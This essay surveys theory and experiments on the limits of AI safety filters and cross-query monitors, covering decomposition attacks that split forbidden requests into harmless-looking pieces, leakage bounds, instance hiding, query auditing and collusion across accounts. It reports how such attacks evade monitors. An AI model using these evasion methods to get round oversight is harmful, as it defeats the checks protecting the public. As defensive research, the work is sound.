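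The paper's discussion of "mosaic prompts" is closer to aggregation. The attacker requests permissible pieces e₁, …, eₙ in separate conversations and combines them with a structure S into an impermissible whole, w = S(e₁, …, eₙ). One example is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Its individual functions may be ordinary code that many programmers want. The filter can ensure that every piece is permissible, but it can't control w, because the attacker assembles it elsewhere. Glukhov and colleagues note that Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole in his fictional laws of robotics, where several robots together poison a person through actions that each seem innocent.

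Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model that may output single letters can, in a sense, supply any forbidden text, but a user who knows how to arrange the letters already has the text. Splitting a result into permissible pieces therefore matters only when the pieces contain something the user lacks. Some of the hardest work in a mathematical result may be in S, as it was when Pomerance and his predecessors worked out how to combine textbook lemmas. But when a prover's planning stage puts all the logic into the lemmas, S is nearly trivial and the pieces contain almost everything. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that people have to assess the risk case by case.

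They also describe an exception. A company could limit its model to a fixed list of approved requests and answers, and check every combination in advance. With 1,000 approved answers, it would have to check about 8 trillion sets of five alone. For a theorem prover, the approved list would amount to a library of known theorems, so the service could no longer prove anything new. They do not expect better classifiers to solve the problem, so they recommend treating it as a matter of computer security, with measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

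### Measuring how much the answers give away

A year later, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) replaced the yes-or-no question about each output with a measure of what the user learns. A security adversary, in the paper's terms, tries to make the model produce a forbidden output and either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary, such as someone who collects lemmas, tries to become more confident of the answer to a forbidden question, and can do so using only permissible answers.

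The measure is impermissible information leakage. If the attacker gives the correct answer a probability of p₀ before the conversation and p₁ afterwards, the leakage is p₁ log(p₁/p₀). With natural logarithms, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 is a leakage of about 1.98. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also a ninefold increase, but the leakage is only about 0.02 because the attacker still has almost no idea of the answer. The expected leakage is the average over the model's possible responses, and it counts only what the attacker learns about forbidden conclusions.

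A defence has the (k, ε) guarantee if this expected leakage is at most ε for any k questions and any attacker in a specified class. The paper also proves that if a defence treats each question separately and each answer alone leaks at most ε, then k answers leak at most kε plus a term that measures how the answers depend on one another. This term is zero when the answers are related only through the truth about the forbidden question.

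For aggregation, the extra term can be the entire leak. For example, a one-bit secret can be split into two pieces. The first is a random bit, and the second is a bit that matches the first if the secret is 0 and differs from it if the secret is 1. Either piece alone leaks nothing, so ε is zero, but the two together reveal the secret. Lemmas that are useful only in combination behave much the same way, and a per-output filter that measured leakage perfectly would still pass every one of them.

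Glukhov and colleagues propose randomised response as a defence. The system returns the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as an empty reply. To keep the leakage per question below ε, t must be at most ε divided by the largest leakage that any single answer could cause. Suppose one answer could leak up to 1 unit and the company wants twenty answers to leak no more than 1 unit in total. Even if the extra term is zero, ε can be at most 0.05, so the system can answer only 5% of the questions. If empty replies are worthless, honest users also get only 5% of the original usefulness on questions the defence covers.

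The paper proves a more general trade-off for every defence with such a guarantee. An honest user can learn only a little more than ε from an answer, except for information that has no bearing on the forbidden question or that makes an attacker more confident of a permissible conclusion. Mathematics unrelated to any hazard could therefore remain fully available. The restriction would mostly affect people who want the same lemma as the attacker for a closely related purpose.

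The guarantee also requires a limit k on the number of questions. At t = 5%, someone who asks for the same lemma 45 times has about a 90% chance of receiving it. To enforce the limit, the company would have to keep a count of each person's questions and, if people can open several accounts, link the accounts that belong to the same person.

Glukhov and colleagues tested inferential attacks on 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that a safety filter had classified as unsafe. A small attacking model broke each question into about six harmless-looking ones, put them to a larger model behind the filter and combined the answers. With Mistral-7B as the attacking model, the mean leakage on the biology questions was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for a standard jailbreak, which tries to make the model answer the forbidden question itself. The filter raised 0.34 flags per attack, compared with 1.15 for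 the jailbreak. The advantage in leakage was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons. The questions were multiple-choice and the models dated from 2024, so the results provide little evidence about research mathematics, but they show that the problem does not depend on a contrived worst case.

### What random answers would mean for a prover

Privacy researchers can often add a little noise to a statistic without making it useless, but this does not work for proofs. If the system changed a step at random, the kernel would normally reject the proof, and the user would know at once that something was wrong.

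The prover could still refuse requests at random, which amounts to randomised response with empty replies. An attacker might not recognise a refusal, because provers often fail to find proofs even when they try. But random refusals would hinder an honest mathematician who needs twenty lemmas as much as an attacker who needs twenty. If the prover answered half of all requests, either of them would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting the full set on the first attempt. Both could try again, so the defence would mainly make mathematics take more work for everyone.

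Another option is to return a true but weaker theorem, such as one with an extra hypothesis or a less precise estimate. This would preserve the kernel's guarantee. Whether it protected anything would depend on the attack, since a weaker estimate may be enough for the attacker. It could also fail honest users, who may need the exact statement.

The theory is also hard to apply to mathematics. The paper's appendix derives a standard rule of information theory, under which an attacker cannot learn more from the answers by processing them further. This makes sense for facts about the world, such as the result of an experiment. But mathematical theorems follow from the axioms, so an ideal reasoner would already know them all and no lemma would leak anything. Real users learn by calculating, and someone who thinks about the same twenty lemmas for another month may find a theorem they had missed.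 A leakage guarantee for a prover would have to specify how much computation the attacker can do after receiving the answers, and the paper's proofs do not include such a limit.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

Companies usually want a filter to be fast and cheap to run. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes the resulting imbalance, in which the filter decides quickly from a shallow analysis while the model can reason for much longer. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem about this imbalance in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a way of producing harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

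The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working at once. Roughly, the model has time to find a hidden instruction and the filter does not. The main construction relies on factoring being hard, so a fast factoring method would break it, although other researchers have built such puzzles from lattice problems.

A companion theorem about outputs constructs a model and a standard of harm for which no efficient filter can separate harmful answers from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main result is contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography that seemed artificial have later become real ones. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

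These theorems show that some models defeat every efficient filter, but not whether a particular commercial prover does. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), a position paper that cites them to support its pessimistic thesis, still allows that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. A prover is a relatively favourable case. Its users may already wait a long time for a proof, so the company can use a slow and careful filter, possibly one as capable as the prover. The theorem about prompts would not cover such a filter.

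The theorems also address a different danger from aggregation, in which each answer really is harmless by itself. In Ball and colleagues' constructions, a single prompt or answer is harmful and the filter cannot detect it. Ball and colleagues propose placing judgement inside the model rather than in an external filter. That could help a prover recognise a request for a disguised attack. But a prover that starts afresh with each request has no more information about the user than an external filter does, and it must still either refuse honest mathematicians or complete the attacker's set.

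## What can be proved about questions that hide their purpose

A filter can act only on what a request reveals, and some requests reveal almost nothing about what the sender wants to know. Martín Abadi, Joan Feigenbaum and Joe Kilian introduced the theory of such requests, called instance hiding, in *On Hiding Information from an Oracle* (first version 1987, full version 1989). In their setting, an asker wants to know f(x) but lacks the computing power to find it, while an answerer can compute f and will do so for any input. The asker turns x into a disguised input y, receives f(y) and uses it to work out f(x). The answerer should be unable to infer x from y.

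Formally, a scheme leaks at most L(x) if the messages are statistically independent of x given L(x). L(x) is usually just the length of x. The definition allows the answerer unlimited computing power, so a disguise that is merely hard to decipher does not satisfy it.

### A disguised logarithm

The discrete logarithm of a number to base 5 modulo 23 is the exponent for which 5 raised to that exponent leaves the number as its remainder on division by 23. Every number from 1 to 22 has one. With a modulus this small, anyone can find it by listing all the powers of 5. No fast method of finding discrete logarithms on ordinary computers is publicly known for moduli hundreds of digits long, and several encryption schemes depend on that.

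Suppose the asker wants the logarithm of 8. The asker picks a random exponent, say 9, and finds that 5⁹ leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 23. Multiplying 8 by 11 gives 88, which leaves 19, so the asker sends 19. The answerer replies that its logarithm is 15. Multiplying by 5⁹ added 9 to the logarithm, so the asker subtracts 9 and gets 6. As a check, 5⁶ is 15,625, which leaves 8. If the subtraction had given a negative number, the asker would have added 22.

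The answerer learns nothing about 8, because the asker was equally likely to send 19 whatever number they had in mind. An asker who wanted the logarithm of 10 would have sent 19 after picking the exponent 12. Each of the 22 possible numbers leads to 19 for exactly one of the 22 possible exponents, so the answerer cannot work out which number it was, even with unlimited computing.

This trick is a random self-reduction. In *The Power of Adaptiveness and Additional Queries in Random-Self-Reductions*, Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues use the term for any fast method of finding f(x) from the values of f at one or more random inputs. *Secure Circuit Evaluation* (Abadi and Feigenbaum, 1990) describes another, for deciding whether a number is a square modulo the product of two suitable primes. To ask about 5 modulo 21, the asker multiplies it by a random square, such as 16, and tosses a coin to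 decide whether to also multiply by −1. If the asker does, the result is −80, which equals 4 modulo 21. The answerer reports that 4 is a square. Multiplying by −1 reverses the answer, so 5 is not a square modulo 21. The answerer doesn't know how the coin fell, so it doesn't learn even whether the true answer was yes or no.

If the asker picks a fresh exponent each time, the disguised questions are unrelated random numbers. Keeping records of them would let the answerer's cross-query monitor count them but not recover any of the originals.

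However, the disguise hides only the number, not the kind of question. In the logarithm scheme, the answerer still sees the base and the modulus. A company that received such a request would know that somebody wanted a discrete logarithm and could refuse all such requests above a certain size. Donald Beaver's thesis, which went online as *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021), gives a version that leaks only the length by letting the length determine the modulus. But someone attacking a real system has to use that system's modulus.

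### What one answerer must learn

Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian's main theorem is that, for an NP-hard problem, no scheme with a single answerer can hide everything except the length of the question unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as the NP-complete ones. The polynomial hierarchy is a sequence of classes of problems, starting with P and NP, in which each new class allows instant answers to problems from the one before. It collapses if the classes stop growing at some level, which most researchers think unlikely. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis does not imply a collapse, though it does show that a widely held assumption of this kind can be false.

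*Complexity-theoretic limitations on blind delegated quantum computation* (Aaronson, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2017) gives a short proof, which is easiest to follow when the asker sends only one question. The proof starts from one recorded question and its reply. Because the question reveals only the length of the input, every other input of that length must have some random choice that would have produced the same question. Anyone who has that choice can check it and use it to decode the recorded reply into the answer for that input. In the modulo-23 example, the single record that 19 has logarithm 15 is enough to find all 22 logarithms, given the right choice for each. For 10 the choice is 12, so its logarithm is 15 − 12 = 3.

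A scheme that leaked only a question's length would therefore give every answer a short certificate that could be checked with the help of one record for each length. For problems in NP, "yes" answers already have short certificates. If the question is whether a statement has a short proof, for example, the proof itself is the certificate. Nobody expects every "no" answer to have one, since it is hard to imagine a short demonstration that a statement has no proof of under a million symbols. If an NP-hard problem had such a scheme, every "no" would have such a certificate, and Chee Yap showed that the hierarchy would then collapse to its third level.

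That argument requires perfect hiding and fails if the messages depend even very slightly on the input. In *Instance-Hiding Interactive Proofs* (2024), Mu and Vasudevan studied schemes in which the answerer must also convince the asker that the answer is yes. They proved that NP-hard problems have no such scheme even if a negligible leak is allowed, again unless the hierarchy collapses. They also showed that k independently disguised questions leak at most k times as much as one.

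They also prove that if a problem that is hard on typical inputs has an instance-hiding proof, then one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography needs them. The two examples above fit this pattern, because cryptographers build schemes on both discrete logarithms and squares modulo a product of primes. Some of the problems that a codebreaker would most like to solve are therefore exceptions to the negative theorem.

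The theorem also depends on how much the asker and answerer can compute. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* points out that if the asker had unlimited time, the answerer could send every question of a given length with its answer, and the asker could search for the right one. Someone who downloads all of Mathlib hides which theorem they need in much the same way.

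A real company, unlike the answerer in the theorem, has limited computing power. Homomorphic encryption relies on this limit. The client encrypts the input, the server computes on it without decrypting it, and the client decrypts the result. Craig Gentry produced the first scheme for arbitrary computations in 2009, and Aaronson and colleagues note that all known schemes rely on cryptographic assumptions. In principle, a company could run its prover this way and never see the theorem. But it would have to choose to offer such a service, whereas the asker with the disguised logarithm only needed an answer to a question that looked ordinary.

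### Several answerers who do not compare notes

The situation is different if the asker can divide the question between answerers. *InstaHide* (2020), a paper on private machine learning, describes the simplest case, in which the asker wants the value of a linear function f and all arithmetic is modulo a prime. To find f(8), the asker picks a random number, say 9, asks one answerer for f(17) and another for f(9), and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each answerer sees only a random number, but together they could subtract 9 from 17 and recover the 8.

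*Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* (Beaver and Feigenbaum, 1990) extended this to every yes-or-no function. If the question is n bits long, n answerers are enough, provided they don't communicate during the questioning. They may confer beforehand.

Suppose, for example, that both secret bits are 1 and the asker wants their product modulo 7. The asker could easily compute this alone, but the same steps work for functions that are too hard for the asker to compute. The asker picks two random multipliers, say 4 and 5, and sends the i-th answerer the numbers 1 + 4i and 1 + 5i. Each answerer multiplies its two numbers.

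| Answerer | Numbers received, modulo 7 | Reply, modulo 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 and 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 and 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 and 2 | 5 |

The replies are three values of the quadratic (1 + 4i)(1 + 5i), and three values determine a quadratic. Its value at i = 0 is the product of the secret bits. The asker computes this as three times the first reply, minus three times the second, plus the third. The result is 6 − 3 + 5 = 8, which is 1 modulo 7.

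Whatever the secret bits are, each answerer is equally likely to receive any of the 49 possible pairs of numbers, so it learns nothing about the bits. But if answerers 1 and 2 shared their numbers, they could recover the bits by doubling answerer 1's numbers and subtracting answerer 2's. Here 2 × 5 − 2 and 2 × 6 − 4 both equal 8, which leaves 1 when divided by 7, so both secret bits are 1. Feigenbaum and colleagues warn that random self-reductions in general can have this weakness, since two questions together may reveal the entire input even when each alone reveals only its length.

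The general method writes f as a polynomial of degree at most n, so n + 1 values are enough, and a refinement needs at least one fewer answerer. But the answerers must evaluate this polynomial at numbers other than 0 and 1, where f is undefined. A machine that can compute f may have no practical way to do that.

Beaver and Feigenbaum also proved that two answerers are enough for any function if the two have no contact, even beforehand. The proof assumes that someone has given each of them a table. One table contains random bits. The other differs from it exactly where the answer is 1, and the same secret shift has scrambled both. Each answerer holds half of the information about the shift. The asker collects both halves, looks up the same position in each table and compares the two bits. Either table alone looks random. For questions of 100 bits, each table would need about 10³⁰ entries.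 Beaver's thesis proves that almost all yes-or-no functions need more than one answerer if an answerer may learn only the question's length.

An asker who trusts nobody may also want evidence that the replies are correct. *Hiding Instances in Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* (Beaver, Feigenbaum and Shoup, 1991) showed that whenever separated provers can convince an asker of the value of f, they can do so in a way that they "do not learn what they are proving". The basic construction uses 2(n + 1) provers. They must be kept separate because, if they colluded, they could work out the question and also convince the asker of a false answer.

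### Applying the theorems to a prover

Deciding whether a statement has a proof of bounded length is NP-complete, so the negative theorem applies to it. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no disguise that works for every statement can hide everything but the statement's length from a single all-powerful prover, so the company must learn something more about at least some statements. The theorem does not specify what. It might be only the branch of mathematics that the statement belongs to, which would tell the company little about why someone wanted a proof. The theorem also does not rule out perfect disguises for narrower families of questions, as the logarithm scheme shows.

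According to the positive theorems, a user could question several provers without revealing anything about the purpose to their operators, as long as the operators did not share logs. The known methods are impractical, however. A formal statement of 200 characters is about 1,600 bits long, so the general method would need roughly 1,600 provers run by companies that kept their records separate. Each prover would have to evaluate an enormous polynomial, a service no company sells. The two-answerer method needs prepared tables that nobody could build. A user who sends different lemmas to different companies avoids these requirements but has no guarantee of secrecy, since each company sees a real lemma and may recognise it.

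Instance hiding conceals the input to a known function, such as the particular number whose logarithm the asker needs. But the hazardous result in cryptanalysis would be a fast method for finding all such logarithms, and a request for that contains no secret number to hide. An attacker could instead reword a lemma in terms of committees or abstract rings, but this is a weaker kind of concealment, because a reader with enough skill and time could still connect it to the hazardous result.

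To hide a lemma in the strong sense, the user would need to turn it into a random theorem and then convert the proof back. This works for logarithms because multiplying by a random power of 5 produces another number whose logarithm the user can ask for instead. Research mathematics has no known operation of this kind, and there is evidence against a general one. Beaver's thesis shows that if satisfiability, the general form of 3-SAT, had a random self-reduction using one question, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

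A disguise would be most useful for a rare bottleneck lemma, since an attacker who needs only popular lemmas can already pass for an honest user. The negative theorem gives some reason to think that no single disguise works for all such lemmas, but a company would still have to check whether the lemma on its list belongs to a family, like the logarithms, that has its own disguise.

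## What can be proved about monitors that see every query

Unlike a per-output filter, a cross-query monitor keeps track of earlier answers, so it can refuse a request because of what they have already revealed. Statisticians needed this kind of monitor long before AI companies did. Hospitals, employers and census offices want to release totals from their databases without exposing anyone's personal details, but a few totals that are harmless on their own can reveal those details when combined.

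### Two totals that reveal a salary

Suppose an employer lets staff ask for total salaries but refuses any total that covers fewer than ten people. Someone asks for the total for a department of twelve and gets $900,000, then asks for the total without the department's head and gets $770,000. Both totals cover at least ten people, but their difference is the head's salary, $130,000. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, call this a differencing attack.

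The size rule is a per-output filter. Query auditing adds a record of past answers. Before answering, an auditor checks whether the new answer, combined with all the previous ones, would reveal a protected value. For totals this is ordinary algebra, because each answer is an equation in the unknown salaries. Checking pairs of answers is not enough. Suppose Ann and Bob together earn $150,000, Bob and Carol $170,000, and Ann and Carol $160,000. No two of these totals determine a salary, but adding the first and third and subtracting the second gives twice Ann's salary, so she earns $70,000.

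The right verdict also depends on what the asker already knows. Shmatikov's lecture slides *Query Auditing* give an example with three answers about four unknowns: x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1 and x + z = 1. If the unknowns can be any real numbers, the equations have infinitely many solutions. But if the asker knows that each unknown is 0 or 1, perhaps because each records whether a patient has a disease, the only solution is x = y = 0 and z = w = 1. A completion set depends on public knowledge in the same way.

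Auditors can sometimes prove that a set of answers is safe. Suppose two patients appear in exactly the same totals and only one of them has the disease. Exchanging their records would leave every answer unchanged, so the answers can't reveal which of them is ill. A theorem in Shmatikov's slides shows that if every patient has such a counterpart, the answers reveal nobody's status. But auditing can require an impractical amount of computation. Dwork and Roth add that if the query language is rich enough, there may be no algorithm that decides whether even two queries form a differencing attack.

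### When a refusal gives the answer away

An auditor that refuses only dangerous questions can reveal the secret by refusing. In an example that Shmatikov credits to Kobbi Nissim, a database holds three real numbers, and the auditor must not let anyone learn any of them. A user asks for their sum and receives 15. The user then asks for the largest number, and the auditor refuses. If the largest were more than 5, the answer would not have shown which number it was or what the other two were, so the auditor would have given it. The refusal therefore means the largest is 5, and since the sum is 15, all three numbers are 5.

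Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed a remedy in which the auditor decides whether to refuse using only the earlier questions and answers and the wording of the new question. The user has the same information and could predict the decision, so a refusal reveals nothing new about the data. In the example, the auditor would refuse because the largest number might be 5. It would also have to refuse if the numbers were 1, 4 and 10, even though the answer would then be harmless. The journal version is titled *Denials leak information* (2013).

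A monitor for a theorem prover could leak information in a similar way. Suppose the prover looks for a proof first, and the monitor withholds the proof only if it would complete an attack. The user could infer from a refusal that the lemma is true and that a proof can be found. This may be most of what an attacker wants, since an attacker can often use a lemma without its proof. The company could prevent this leak by running the monitor before the prover starts, using only the lemma's statement and the record of past requests.

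That would still not be simulatable auditing, because the user could not predict the verdict without knowing which hazardous results are on the company's watch-list. Each refusal would therefore reveal something about the list. Publishing the list would remove this leak, but attackers would then learn which results are worth pursuing.

### Noise and privacy budgets

Researchers have largely moved from refusing questions to answering them with small errors. Under differential privacy, a database adds random noise to its answers so that no single person's record has much effect on them. A system is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.05, that factor is about 1.05. According to NIST, the American standards agency, large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used the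 method successfully.

Each answer reveals a little more, and in the simplest analysis the values of ε add up. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) describes the total as a budget that the system's designer must divide among its parts, a practice called privacy budgeting. For example, to answer twenty counting questions with a total ε of 1, the designer can assign 0.05 to each. A standard method would then give each count an average error of about 20 people. This hardly matters if the true count is 100,000, but it hides whether any particular person is included. With 2,000 questions and the same total ε, the average error would grow to about 2,000. Dwork and Roth state that, whatever the technique, overly accurate answers to too many questions eventually destroy privacy.

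In *The Privacy of the Analyst and The Power of the State*, Dwork, Naor and Vadhan (2012) proved that a differentially private system whose answers do not depend on earlier questions can answer only about n² counting questions with useful accuracy, where n is the number of records. A system with memory can answer exponentially many. If several servers split the work, they must therefore exchange records of past questions or accept the lower limit. Jonathan Ullman later proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a system with realistic computing power cannot reach the higher number for arbitrary questions about complex data.

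Shared memory also creates a privacy problem, because the answers one analyst receives can reveal what other analysts have asked. The same could happen with a prover whose monitor keeps a single record for all customers. If the monitor refuses a lemma only after someone has requested the lemmas it could be combined with, the refusal reveals something about other customers' research.

The kernel would reject a noisy proof, so a prover could use only the budget from differential privacy, and a budget requires a limit on how much each answer adds to the total. In the counting example, each answer adds at most 0.05, whatever the others are. A lemma has no such fixed limit because it may be useless until the user has the others, which is also why the leakage bound of Glukhov and colleagues needs an extra term. Differential privacy also hides facts about individuals while letting analysts learn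 general truths, such as that smoking causes cancer, and a hazardous theorem is a general truth.

A budget per account would also fail if several accounts belonged to one person. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) lists collusion among users as a main weakness of refusing database queries, along with the computational burden of tracking past ones. Privacy theorists often treat all colluding analysts as one, as *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* does. Others assume a limit on the number of colluders. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) studies AI services that search documents for many customers, and its noise-based guarantee holds only up to such a limit. A database can treat the whole public as one analyst, since noisy answers to shared questions may still be useful. If a prover treated all its customers as one, their combined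 requests would soon include a great many ordinary lemmas, among them some complete sets of the lemmas needed for a hazardous result.

### Who ends up with the answers

In August 2026, Sun and colleagues extended their honest-user argument from language models in general to monitors with a complete record of every request. They define a linkable group as a set of requests that the service can attribute to one source, such as an account, and an access coalition as a set of users or accounts whose answers end up in one place. The service would need to identify the coalitions but can identify only the groups, because coalitions pool their answers on computers outside the service. The answers to matched benign requests are never combined with the rest of a completion set.

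Suppose that three accounts each request one lemma behind the quadratic sieve: the squares lemma, the smoothness lemma and the dependence lemma. One person assembling a factoring method may own all three accounts, or they may belong to a student, an analytic number theorist and an engineer working on error-correcting codes, who have never met. The wording, times and account names could be identical in both cases, so the monitor would receive the same input and have to act in the same way. If it allows all three requests, the attacker succeeds in the first case, and if it blocks any of them, it turns away an honest user in the second.

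This is the swapping argument from query auditing, but here it works in the attacker's favor. Two different situations produce the same record, so nobody can tell from the record which one occurred.

Sun and colleagues prove that further analysis of the same record cannot help the monitor, because classifier scores, summaries and even the internal activations of the model that answers the requests are all calculated from what the service already has. The monitor can't learn from experience either, because it gets no feedback on whether a block stopped an attacker or an honest user. In their account, memory can only preserve existing evidence about pooling.

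The proof shows that a record may not be enough to determine who pools the answers, but some records still contain useful evidence. For example, three new accounts that appear within the same minute are more likely to belong to one person than three accounts that are years old. How accurate a monitor can be therefore depends on how much evidence of this kind it has.

### How many requests a monitor must block

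One kind of monitor must stop every attack that the record leaves possible. Sun and colleagues represent the problem as a hypergraph, in which each point is a request and each edge joins a minimal set of requests whose answers would complete a harmful task. An edge can join any number of points, which matters because three lemmas may be dangerous together even when no two of them are. Spera points out that a graph whose arrows run only from one item to another cannot represent a rule that requires several items at once.

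Since any set of requests might belong to one coalition, the monitor must block at least one request in every edge. A set of requests that includes at least one from every edge is called a transversal, and the monitor must block at least τ(H) requests, the size of the smallest transversal. Suppose a completion set consists of lemmas A and B, and that three people request A and two others request B. Any of the three might be working with either of the two, so there are six edges. The monitor can cover them all by blocking both requests for B. If it blocks only one request, a coalition could still obtain both lemmas. It must therefore block two requests even if at most one of the five people is an attacker.

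A real monitor may have to block more, because it must rule on each request before later ones arrive. If the two requests for B arrive first and the monitor allows them, it must then block all three requests for A. In the experiment described below, a real-time monitor denied 22.35% of the matched benign requests, while the best choice with hindsight would have denied 17.12%.

Most companies would accept some risk in order to refuse fewer honest users. To measure this trade-off, Sun and colleagues assume that nothing visible distinguishes the attacker's request for a given piece from the matched benign requests for it, so that each is equally likely to be the attacker's. If there are c matched benign requests, a rule that blocks the attacker's request with probability r must also block cr benign ones on average. For each task, the monitor does best to target the piece with the fewest matched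 benign requests. Let D be the sum of these smallest numbers over all the tasks that the monitor protects against, and let B be the average number of matched benign requests it may block. If an attacker gets one attempt at each piece, the lowest worst-case success rate that any monitor can achieve is

attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D).

For example, suppose a prover's monitor guards against two hazardous results, and their least requested lemmas have 5 and 15 matched benign requests, so D is 20. If the company will tolerate five wrongful refusals on average, the monitor can secretly draw one random number and, with probability 25%, block every request for both lemmas. Otherwise it blocks nothing, so attackers succeed 75% of the time. A separate draw for each result would wrongly refuse the same number of requests on average, but an attacker satisfied with either result would then succeed about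 94% of the time.

In the data collected by Sun and colleagues, D is 1,998 out of 11,393 matched benign requests, so stopping every attack would mean denying 17.54% of these requests. If at most 1% could be denied, even an ideal monitor would leave attackers with a worst-case success rate of about 94%. The average over tasks is more favourable to the defender, because the monitor can concentrate on the tasks that take the fewest denials to disrupt. It could stop a quarter of the tasks by denying 2.23% of the benign requests.

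These results change if the visible groups contain useful evidence. The figure of 17.54% applies when each honest user appears only once, under a new identity. If honest requests for a piece keep coming from the same recognisable group, while the attacker's come from an unfamiliar one, a monitor can stop every single-attempt attack by blocking unfamiliar groups, which denies only about 0.80% of matched benign requests. Sun and colleagues also drew 800 random groupings between these extremes. With a limit of 1%, the median attack success rate was 80%, and the rate was between 36% and 91% in nine-tenths of the groupings.

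### When attackers can try again

Honest users often repeat a request after a refusal, and attackers can too. Let R be the number of attempts that anyone may make at each piece. Let β be the share of honest requests that the monitor blocks, including repeats, and let d be the share of honest projects that need one of the pieces it targets. Under the same assumption that the attacker is indistinguishable from honest users, the lowest achievable success rate is

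attack success = max{0, 1 − β/(d[R − (R − 1)β])}.

With d = 0.0506 and β = 1%, attackers succeed about 80% of the time when R = 1 and 90% when R = 2. With sixteen attempts, they succeed nearly 99% of the time.

The difference arises because the monitor must refuse a project on every attempt to stop it. In an example with 10,000 honest projects, 506 need a targeted piece. With one attempt each, a 1% limit lets the monitor turn away 100 projects on average, about a fifth of the 506, so it can also stop about a fifth of attacks. With two attempts, turning away just 50 projects produces about 100 refusals among 10,050 requests, which uses up the limit, so the monitor can stop only about a tenth of attacks.

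The loss in this case comes entirely from counting refusals. If the company instead limits the share f of honest projects that it turns away altogether, the formula becomes max{0, 1 − f/d}, and the number of attempts doesn't affect an ideal monitor. At f = 1%, attackers succeed about 80% of the time for any R. The choice between the two limits matters because a mathematician who is refused twice on one lemma has lost only one lemma.

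Repeated attempts do more damage to a monitor that sometimes allows a request it has just blocked, as they do to a filter that refuses at random. To withstand unlimited attempts, the monitor must always block at least one piece of the hazardous result, including when honest users ask for it. Attackers can also learn from which requests the monitor allows, but the monitor gets no comparable information about whether its decisions were right. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, this kind of learning raised the median attack success rate from 47.2% to 99.4%.

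### A test with 91 tasks

The experiment used synthetic cybersecurity programming tasks, which ran only in an isolated environment. Each task had two to six parts. Sun and colleagues kept a task only if two commercial models refused it as a whole, the attacker's own model could not complete it directly, and the service's answers to the separate parts worked when joined. Of 491 tasks, 262 met these conditions. The main set was the 91 of these in which every part had at least ten matched benign requests. Automatic tests confirmed that each benign request produced code that did the same job as the attacker's part.

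Sun and colleagues compared eight practical methods. Some judged only the current request, while others grouped similar requests, summarised the history or kept a ledger of what users had obtained. A method was acceptable only if it denied at most 1% of matched benign requests and at most 0.5% of ordinary requests on unrelated subjects. These are the main results for attackers who had one attempt at each part:

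| Monitor | Attacks that succeeded | Matched benign requests denied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Best practical method within both limits | 97.64% | 0.64% |
| Perfect knowledge of what each request provides, with one ledger for all users | 0% | 22.34% |
| Knowledge of who pools the answers | 0% | 0% |

The last result follows from a calculation. A monitor that knows which users form coalitions can allow every request until one coalition is about to complete a task, then block only the final part. The monitor with perfect knowledge of the requests has to treat all users as a single coalition, so it also blocks users whose answers are never combined. Giving each visible group its own ledger avoids this problem, but on a second set of tasks, attackers whose identities the service could not link succeeded every time.

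Most of the methods could recognise the relevant requests. Five of the eight scored a request for one of the 365 parts higher than an unrelated request at least 96.9% of the time. But they could not tell which of these requests came from attackers. The best acceptable method blocked 0.65% of attackers' requests and 0.64% of matched benign ones. Sun and colleagues also tried 1,381 threshold settings on the second set of tasks. The median ratio of the attackers' blocking rate to the benign rate was 1.03, which is far too small a difference to be useful.

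The practical methods might have done better with more resources. The four that used a language model as a judge chose a small one, with two billion parameters, and showed it only short extracts from a few earlier requests. Sun and colleagues planned to use a larger judge but found it too expensive. When they asked a model with 35 billion parameters directly whether a small set of requests completed a task, it could catch every set that did only by also flagging 48.3% of the sets that didn't. Even an ideal monitor would leave a success rate of about 94% under the 1% limit, so without evidence about pooling, better judges could have improved the worst-case result by only a few percentage points.

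The benchmark could show when a defense worked. In one easier setting, a method stopped every human attacker who was limited to one attempt, but a second attempt raised the attackers' average success rate to about 99%.

The share of harmless requests that the perfect ledger blocks depends on which requests the company counts. In the second set of tasks, it denied 25.49% of matched benign requests. But in one simulation these made up only 0.061% of all harmless traffic, so the ledger would have blocked about 0.016% of harmless requests overall. Sun and colleagues warn that the overall figure can make a monitor seem much less disruptive than it is. A company might still reasonably accept the denials if such requests were rare and the potential harm was large, though the specialists who needed those answers would bear nearly all of the burden.

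### From small programs to lemmas

The argument about identical records applies to any service whose users can combine answers elsewhere, including a prover, because it doesn't depend on the requests being for code. The transversal bound also carries over, since it uses only the completion sets and the list of requests. The percentages transfer much less well, because Sun and colleagues generated the matched benign requests themselves and chose how to group them. They say the groupings are not estimates of how real users behave.

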